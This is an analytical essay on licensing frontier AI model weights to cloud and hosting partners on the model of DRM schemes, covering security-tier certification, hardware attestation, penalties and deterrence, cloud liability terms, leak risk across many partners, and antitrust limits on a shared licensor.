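PlayReady lets device makers assess their own products. Mitch and colleagues found good evidence against self-assessment for anything important. The US health department initially relied on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of medical data. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found, among other failures, that some did not use multifactor authentication. Many of those contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

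Outside tests can also be poor. Independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used for payment-card certification missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The licence should require human testers to attack the site, as well as automated scans and a document review.

The developer would choose and pay the assessors. One team would start from the internet with no special access, another would have a real administrator's account, and a third would have physical access to a machine. Each team would try to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the real model, with much the same purpose as HDCP's imitation keys. The assessors would also check a sample of accelerators, as the SL5 draft recommends, to confirm that the chips block the host from accessing their memory and reject unsigned firmware.

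A certificate would last one year, or until the partner changed its hardware, moved the machines, or took on a new subcontractor with access to them, whichever came first. The RAND sketch for federal use similarly limits an authorisation to a set period, such as two years, and requires a new assessment after major changes to a model. Unlike under AACS LA's safe harbour, a pass would not have to limit the partner's liability, and it would never do so for anything the assessors had not tested. If they attacked the servers but overlooked the backups, a theft from the backups would still be the partner's breach.

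Attestation would cover the time between tests. A Blu-ray player may go years without a network connection, and AACS LA may learn that someone has broken into it only when its keys appear online. Servers in a commercial data centre are nearly always connected and can report their state every few minutes. The SL5 draft calls for continuous checks of this kind, with logs that reveal any attempt to alter them. An air-gapped site could not report to the developer, so it would need more frequent visits.

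Attestation covers only the machine, so it does not show whether somebody has left a door open. It also identifies a chip but not the building it is in, so a partner could move a server from a secure site to a less secure one. Inspectors would have to seal the racks and compare the serial numbers with the developer's list.

A more basic difficulty with certification is that assessors have no settled standard to test against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews the most widely used security standards and concludes that none of them was designed for training frontier models. For example, they pay too little attention to checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that a developer saves during training. The review covers only data centres with a single owner and a single user. A cloud company that runs several developers' models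 would presumably be harder to assess.

NIST, the US standards agency, has released a draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, that proposes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief accredit its buildings, but it lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

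A licensor does not have to wait for a public standard. AACS LA wrote its own test plan, and a developer with a few partners could do the same, starting from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adding rules for weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank that consulted 21 experts, recommends building a standard in phases, starting with current best practice. Governments already use outside assessors in a related field. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the US Commerce Department approved the consultancy to oversee security for the GPU section of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at the Saudi university KAUST. The firm has an interest in more work of this kind, and the example concerns chips, not weights.

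With private test plans, a cloud company that hosts models for five developers might have to pass five different sets of tests, and qualified assessors are probably scarce. When the US government's approval scheme for cloud services could not keep up with applications, some agencies used unapproved services. A developer with customers waiting would be tempted to use uncertified sites, so the licence should require the key service to withhold keys from any site without a valid certificate.

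### Which partner gets which model

Streaming services set a minimum security level for each version of a film, and the developer would likewise set one for each model and each way of hosting it. The table grades the models by the harm a thief could do with them.

| What theft of the model would mean | SL2 site | SL3 site | SL4 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly commercial loss | Weights on developer-run machines | Weights on partner-run machines | Weights on partner-run machines |
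| Substantial help to serious criminals | Queries only | Weights on developer-run machines | Weights on partner-run machines |
| A strategic advantage for a hostile state | Queries only | Queries only | Weights on developer-run machines |

A partner without a certificate would get only query access, whichever model it wanted. The table omits models that need SL5 because, under the SL5 draft, they would run on a network that outside customers could not reach.

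The minimum is one level lower for developer-run machines because the partner's administrators have no accounts on them. It is not lower still because the partner's staff can reach the hardware. Some developers may think even a one-level reduction is too generous for an SL2 site, and they could remove the top-left entry without changing the others.

### One partner with two data centres

A cloud company has a new data centre in the north and an older one in the south. In January it applies to host two models, an office assistant and a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It wants to run both itself, at both sites. The developer rates theft of the assistant as a commercial loss and theft of the security model as substantial help to criminals.

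The application lists every server and accelerator, the software on them, the subcontractors, and everyone who may enter the machine rooms. Assessors spend February and March at the two sites. The northern site meets the interim rules for SL3. At the southern site, the assessor with an administrator's account copies the decoy through the partner's backup system. The site therefore fails SL3, but it qualifies for SL2 because it withstands the outside attacks.

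The partner may therefore run the assistant itself in the north, and the developer will run the security model there. In the south, the developer runs the assistant and keeps it off the partner's backup system, and customers can use the security model only by querying another site. The partner can repair the backup system and reapply for SL3.

In April the developer sends the encrypted weights. When a server in the north starts, its accelerator signs a report of the firmware and software it has loaded. The developer's key service checks that the site's certificate is valid, that the chip is on the site's list, that the software is an approved version, and that the table allows this model at this site. It then encrypts the key to the weights so that only the protected hardware in that server can open it.

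The developer requires the server to renew its permission every 15 minutes for the security model and every 24 hours for the assistant. A short interval limits how long an altered machine can keep working, but a broken network connection could then interrupt the service for every customer. The assistant has the longer interval because its customers would lose more from an outage than the developer would gain from the stricter check.

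At 2.10 one morning in July, a server that runs the security model reports firmware that the developer has not approved. The key service does not renew the server's permission, and by 2.25 the accelerator has erased the weights. Other servers take over the affected customers. The developer also stops issuing new keys for the security model at the northern site, while the assistant continues as before.

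The partner must leave the server as it is until one of its engineers and one of the developer's can examine it together. They find that a technician replaced a faulty part and installed newer firmware with it. The firmware is harmless, but the technician works for a subcontractor that was not on the list. The partner adds the company to the list, the assessors check its staff and procedures, and the developer resumes issuing keys.

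If the engineers found no innocent explanation, or if several servers failed on the same night, the developer would limit the whole site to queries and assume that somebody had copied the weights. It could not rely on the erasure, because an attacker who controlled the accelerator's firmware could ignore the instruction and keep using the key. Through attestation, the developer would have learned when something changed, perhaps months before a stolen copy appeared.

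### A model has no low-resolution version

The southern site shows the main weakness of tiers for weights. An old phone can still get the whole film at a lower resolution, but the developer has no equivalent lower-grade copy of the security model to send there.

The developer could offer a smaller model, but one with half the ability to find flaws might miss those that customers pay to have found. Storing each weight with fewer bits makes the file smaller, yet the compressed model usually keeps most of its ability, so a thief would want it almost as much. The developer could also train a separate version without the most dangerous skills, but for a security model those are largely the skills that customers want.

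Query access is a better substitute, because the partner can still sell the model's full ability without holding the file. For many customers, the location of the weights makes no practical difference, but it matters to a ministry whose network has no outside connection or a bank that may not send its data to another site. These customers are the most likely to need weights in their own buildings, which may be the hardest to certify. Disney+ could lower its minimum security level for Linux users with little apparent harm, but a developer that made a similar exception for a ministry would be exposing an entire model.

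Tiers could also leave fewer companies holding the weights. Mitch and colleagues report that the cost of security rules keeps some small companies out of US defence work, and SL3 would probably be easier for Amazon or Microsoft to meet than for a regional cloud company. Attackers would have fewer sites to target, but the same defences would protect more developers' models. Free advice and shared test results would be a safer way to help smaller partners than a lower standard.

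A model's sensitivity can also change after delivery. Studios guard a film most carefully before and just after its release, and its value to pirates then tends to fall. A model, however, may become more dangerous long after release, as users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. A year later, the assistant in the example might turn out to be nearly as good as the security model at finding software flaws.

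Mitch and colleagues' mandatory scheme would grade models by the computation used to train them, with the strictest tier above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training computation is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it stays the same when people discover what a model can do. A developer could use it to set a provisional minimum grade, then raise the grade if later tests justified it. Because a higher grade would reduce the developer's sales, an outside evaluator should have the power to require one.

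The licence would need a clause for such changes. If the developer moved the assistant up one row in sensitivity, the table would no longer allow the partner to run it in the north and would bar its weights from the south. The developer could enforce this by changing the minimum in its key service, which is much faster than AACS LA's process for changing the rules for players. At the next renewal, the southern servers would lose permission to hold the weights, and customers there would switch to queries. The partner may have bought those servers just for this model, so it would have a fair claim to notice or compensation when the discovery was not urgent.

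A model's sensitivity can also fall. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a theft gives criminals little they could not already get, so the developer could let more partners run its model. The developer should be slower to lower a grade than to raise one, because a partner that received the weights under looser rules may have copied them before the developer changes its mind.

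## Penalties, revocation and bargaining power when a leak is permanent

A developer that catches a partner breaking its weight licence can withhold keys, claim damages or refuse to send later models. None of these steps affects a stolen copy, because decrypted weights run on the thief's machines without another key. Enforcement therefore has to work mainly before a leak, by giving partners a reason to keep their safeguards in place.

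### What revocation can still do

When AACS LA revokes a Blu-ray player's keys, it protects future discs. For weights, the closest equivalent is to refuse a partner the next model. The developer can also stop the partner from decrypting the current model again if the partner's servers need permission each time. But an administrator who has saved the decrypted weights elsewhere can still use them without permission.

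A promise to delete the file doesn't help much either. When a manufacturer's licence ends, AACS LA can require the manufacturer to certify in writing that it has destroyed its unused keys and to list them. AACS LA knows which keys it issued, so it can check the list for gaps. A developer can't check for deletion in the same way because, although it knows how many encrypted copies it delivered, it doesn't know how many decrypted copies somebody has made.

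Revocation can still limit what a thief gets if the weights can only be copied slowly. If a small site can send out only 40 kilobytes a second and the developer cuts it off after 30 days, the thief gets about a tenth of a one-terabyte model, which is probably useless without the rest. Without such a limit, a 10-gigabit connection can carry the whole model in about 13 minutes, so a server that renews its permission every 15 minutes could lose all of it between two checks.

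Quick revocation also protects later models. If an intruder hides in a partner's systems for a year while the developer delivers a new model every four months, the intruder could copy three models. Cutting the partner off after a month would limit the loss to one. That model would lose commercial value as better ones appeared, but it might still be good enough for a criminal to use in cyberattacks.

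Partners that want later models have another reason to be careful. If a cloud company makes $200 million a year from hosting a developer's models and expects to do so for another five years, losing the business would cost it $1 billion. The developer may be able to end the arrangement without proving a breach. AACS LA's production licence runs for five years and then renews annually, and AACS LA can decline to renew it on six months' notice. A developer could use one-year terms from the start and not renew a careless partner's licence.

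The threat of withholding future models deters only those who value the partnership. An employee offered money for the weights has no hosting profits to lose, and a company close to bankruptcy may not expect to be in business when the next model is released.

### When a safeguard is cheaper to skip

A partner that cares only about the penalty will install a safeguard if

chance of detection × penalty > cost of the safeguard.

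There seem to be no public data on how often developers detect such breaches, so the figures here are illustrative. With a 20 percent chance of detection in a year and a penalty of $8 million, the largest fixed sum in the AACS licence, the expected penalty for skipping a safeguard is $1.6 million a year. A partner saves money by skipping any safeguard that costs more than that. For example, keeping two guards at one door around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year, which costs $876,000 at $50 an hour. Guarding two such doors would cost $1.752 million, so a partner would save money by leaving both unguarded and risking the penalty.

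The table shows the most that a partner would spend on a safeguard to avoid each penalty.

| Chance of detection | $8 million penalty | $100 million penalty | $1 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $400,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 20 percent | $1.6 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| 80 percent | $6.4 million | $80 million | $800 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 80 percent deters a partner as much as quadrupling the penalty. It is also easier to negotiate, since a partner may accept more inspections but refuse a penalty that could ruin it.

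A developer that discovers missing safeguards only after a leak is in a much worse position. Suppose skipping a safeguard raises the yearly chance of a leak from 1 to 3 percent, and the developer can trace half of all leaks to the right partner. Skipping the safeguard adds only one percentage point to the partner's yearly chance of paying a penalty. An $8 million penalty therefore adds $80,000 to the partner's expected costs, and the penalty would have to be $160 million to add the original $1.6 million.

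The licence should therefore penalise a missing safeguard as soon as an inspector finds it, even if nobody has stolen anything. Unlike AACS LA's licence, it should not let partners escape the penalty by fixing the breach within 30 days. A partner that reports its own lapse could pay less, since it would otherwise have a reason to hide it.

### What a host owes under a standard cloud contract

Cloud companies' standard terms are far from this. The AWS (2026) customer agreement, updated in June, generally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. Neither side is liable for lost profits or the value of the customer's content. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help secure that content, but makes the customer responsible for configuring the services properly and for any encryption. Google Cloud caps liability at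 12 months' fees or $500, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas, a website that collects such clauses.

DRM contracts cap the licensor's liability, whereas a standard cloud contract caps the liability of the company that holds somebody else's secrets. AACS LA owes a manufacturer no more than the fees the manufacturer has paid, but the manufacturer, which holds the secrets, can owe $8 million.

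Large developers presumably negotiate their own terms, which are not public, so the standard agreement only shows where talks might start. The cap might not be their main problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. Even if only part of that paid for the service that leaked the weights, a cap of one year's fees could be hundreds of times the AACS penalty. Under the same cap, a small developer that pays $2 million a year could recover at most $2 million.

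The excluded losses matter more than the liability cap, because a developer whose weights leak mainly loses the value of the model and the profit from selling access to it, and the standard terms rule out claims for both. Raising the cap would not help unless the parties also removed those exclusions or agreed a fixed sum, as AACS LA does. A fixed sum also means that nobody has to prove in court what the model was worth.

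That would be hard to prove. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's value should exceed $1 trillion when it sells shares to the public. But that figure covers the whole company, including its staff, customers and future models, most of which would survive a theft. An estimate based on revenue is lower. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a leak cost Anthropic 1 percent of one quarter's sales, it would lose $168 million, or 21 times the AACS penalty.

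Neither estimate includes the harm criminals might do to other people with the model. Those victims are not parties to the contract, and the developer and the partner would probably pay for only a small part of the damage. Left to themselves, the two companies may therefore agree on a penalty that covers their own losses but is too small for the risk to everyone else.

### Bonds, insurance and the law

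Raising a penalty beyond what the partner could pay adds no deterrence. A company with $50 million in assets has no more to lose from a $1 billion penalty than from a $50 million one. The developer could instead ask the partner to deposit a bond with a third party before receiving the weights, and could then collect after a breach without years of litigation like those in the Kaleidescape case. If the partner borrowed the money for a $100 million bond at 6 percent, it would pay about $6 million a year in interest and would probably raise its prices to cover that.

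Insurance also makes it more likely that somebody can pay, and an insurer would have its own reason to inspect the site. But insurance can weaken deterrence, because a partner with full cover loses little from a breach unless its premium depends on its safeguards. Insurers have little history to use in pricing the theft of a frontier model. According to CBS News, Anthropic concedes that it may not be able to insure itself adequately.

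Criminal law can deter employees whom contractual damages would barely affect. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and an administrator has more to fear from prison than from a claim against the employer. Companies face some pressure too. *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department announced guidance in December 2026 on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. A partner with good records of its safeguards may therefore be in a better position if prosecutors investigate it.

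Export law could have added penalties that do not depend on a developer's willingness to sue, but the US government withdrew the rule that set security conditions for storing weights abroad. None of these measures would do much to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States. Penalties help against such thieves only if they persuade the partner to build better defences.

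### Five partners or fifty

Each extra partner is another place where the weights can leak. If each partner independently has a 2 percent chance of a leak each year, the chance that none of *n* partners has a leak in a given year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of partners | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 percent | 40 percent |
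| 50 | 64 percent | 99 percent |

The 2 percent is illustrative, and real partners would differ. For fifty partners to be as safe together as five at 2 percent, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.2 percent. The additional partners would probably be smaller companies with less money for security, so their risk is more likely to be higher than the first five's. The number of companies can also be a misleading measure of risk, since a cloud company that keeps the weights in twenty data centres has more doors, staff and machines to protect than one that keeps them in a single building.

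Partners' risks are not fully independent, because companies that buy from the same few suppliers can share a security flaw. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure and on TSMC for advanced chips, though its warning about TSMC concerns supply rather than security.

Suppose half of each partner's 2 percent risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a flaw in an accelerator that all of them use. The yearly chance of at least one leak falls to about 6 percent for five partners and 40 percent for fifty, because some of the failures coincide. But the shared flaw also creates a 1 percent chance each year that every partner leaks at once.

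The extra leaks may not matter much for a single model, since one stolen copy is enough. A flaw shared by every partner's chips is a bigger problem for revocation. Customers can move to another partner if one fails, but with a shared flaw the developer must either shut down its service everywhere or leave the weights exposed until the flaw is fixed. Using different chips at different partners would make a total shutdown less likely, but a thief could then target the weakest chips.

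A developer that cares mainly about theft therefore has good reason to license few partners, but it then depends more on each of them.

### Developers that depend on their partners

A DRM licensor could refuse keys to a small television maker and lose almost nothing, but few developers could refuse weights to their main hosts with so little loss. NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?* reports that Anthropic told investors that AWS, Google and Microsoft are both its suppliers and its competitors, and that they could restrict its computing capacity or charge more for it. Anthropic has nevertheless committed to spending about $750 billion on computing from the three.

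Anthropic also has a large contract with SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's. Hindustan Times puts the commitment at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If it took its weights off a host after a breach, it could lose sales and still have to pay for the unused machines.

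Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so OpenAI might breach their agreement by refusing Microsoft the next model, unless the unpublished terms make access conditional on security. A chip supplier can also be hard to replace, because a developer may have no alternative hardware of similar speed.

Governments may be the hardest partners to discipline. An agency might keep outside inspectors off a classified network, and it can be both the developer's customer and its regulator. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon among the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors. A developer that depended on a government for contracts and approval would probably hesitate to withdraw its keys over a failed inspection.

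This dependence weakens the threat of exclusion but also gives some partners a reason to protect the weights. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If a leak reduced Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose money even if no court ordered it to pay. It would also have to reassure the other companies that keep valuable data on its machines.

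Having a few large partners also helps with detection, because a developer with only five hosts can inspect every building several times a year. The higher chance of detection strengthens deterrence, which partly makes up for a penalty that the developer might hesitate to demand.

A developer can also choose sanctions that it would be willing to use. Few partners would believe a threat to end an $11-billion-a-year relationship over an unlocked server cage, but they would believe a threat to stop sending keys to one building until the partner fixes the problem, or to launch the next model at another host three months earlier. These sanctions harm the developer much less, and the key service can apply the first one automatically, so no manager has to decide whether to offend an investor.

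Timing also affects bargaining power. A cloud company that wants a ten-year contract has a reason to accept inspections and a proper penalty, but it has much less reason once the developer has signed and is committed to paying. Security terms therefore belong in the contract for computing capacity, not in a later agreement.

### One licensor or many

If each developer negotiates alone, a host can resist strict terms by offering its capacity to a less demanding developer. A single industry-wide licensor, on the model of AACS LA, would make that harder. The host would face one set of requirements and one set of tests, and would risk losing every developer's business after a serious breach. Developers could also warn each other, so a host that failed to protect one developer's weights could not keep holding the others' without their knowledge.

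A common licensor would share some of AACS LA's weaknesses. Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI both develop models and run data centres, so companies bound by the rules could help write them. Members might settle for rules that the least secure of them could already meet. A single key service for every developer would also be an extremely valuable target, as the leak of HDCP's master key showed for video.

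Competition law is a further obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, but condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint pause in AI development could fall into that category.

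Security rules for hosts carry less antitrust risk because they do not limit how many models a developer trains or sells. But a cloud company that failed certification could argue that competitors had agreed to boycott it. A common licensor would also strengthen developers' bargaining position partly by ending their competition over terms. Developers could not count on safety as a defence. As Felstead recounts, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

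Developers have reason to take the antitrust risk seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Six days later, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), people who subscribe to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their proposed class action claims that the four companies unlawfully agreed to slow development. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses, so ignoring even a weak claim could be expensive.

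US authorities currently offer little formal guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) notes that the inquiry covers joint licensing arrangements and conditional dealing, both of which a common licensor would probably involve. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed to signs that uncertainty already discourages cooperation, such as a joint safety evaluation in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic limited to publicly released models.

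A broad exemption looks unlikely. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. The article also describes a more promising precedent from 2014, when US authorities stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as opposed to information about prices, output or customers. Warnings about a host's faulty firmware would fit that description much better than a joint decision to stop supplying the host.

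Antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The two views are compatible, and they suggest that a joint body should set safety standards without using them to restrict competition.

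It could write a minimum security standard, approve assessors and publish the results for each site, with the same tests and fees for every host that applies. Each developer would then decide alone which hosts to supply, what to pay them and what penalties to demand. Felstead discusses a similar arrangement for pauses, in which each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor, and considers it more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, though still risky. Developers could start with the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

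This arrangement would weaken deterrence somewhat, because a host that failed an inspection might still find a developer willing to supply it. But that developer would know about the failure, and a later leak would be much harder to excuse. Separate contracts would also let each developer keep its own key service, so an intruder who broke into one service could not unlock every company's weights.
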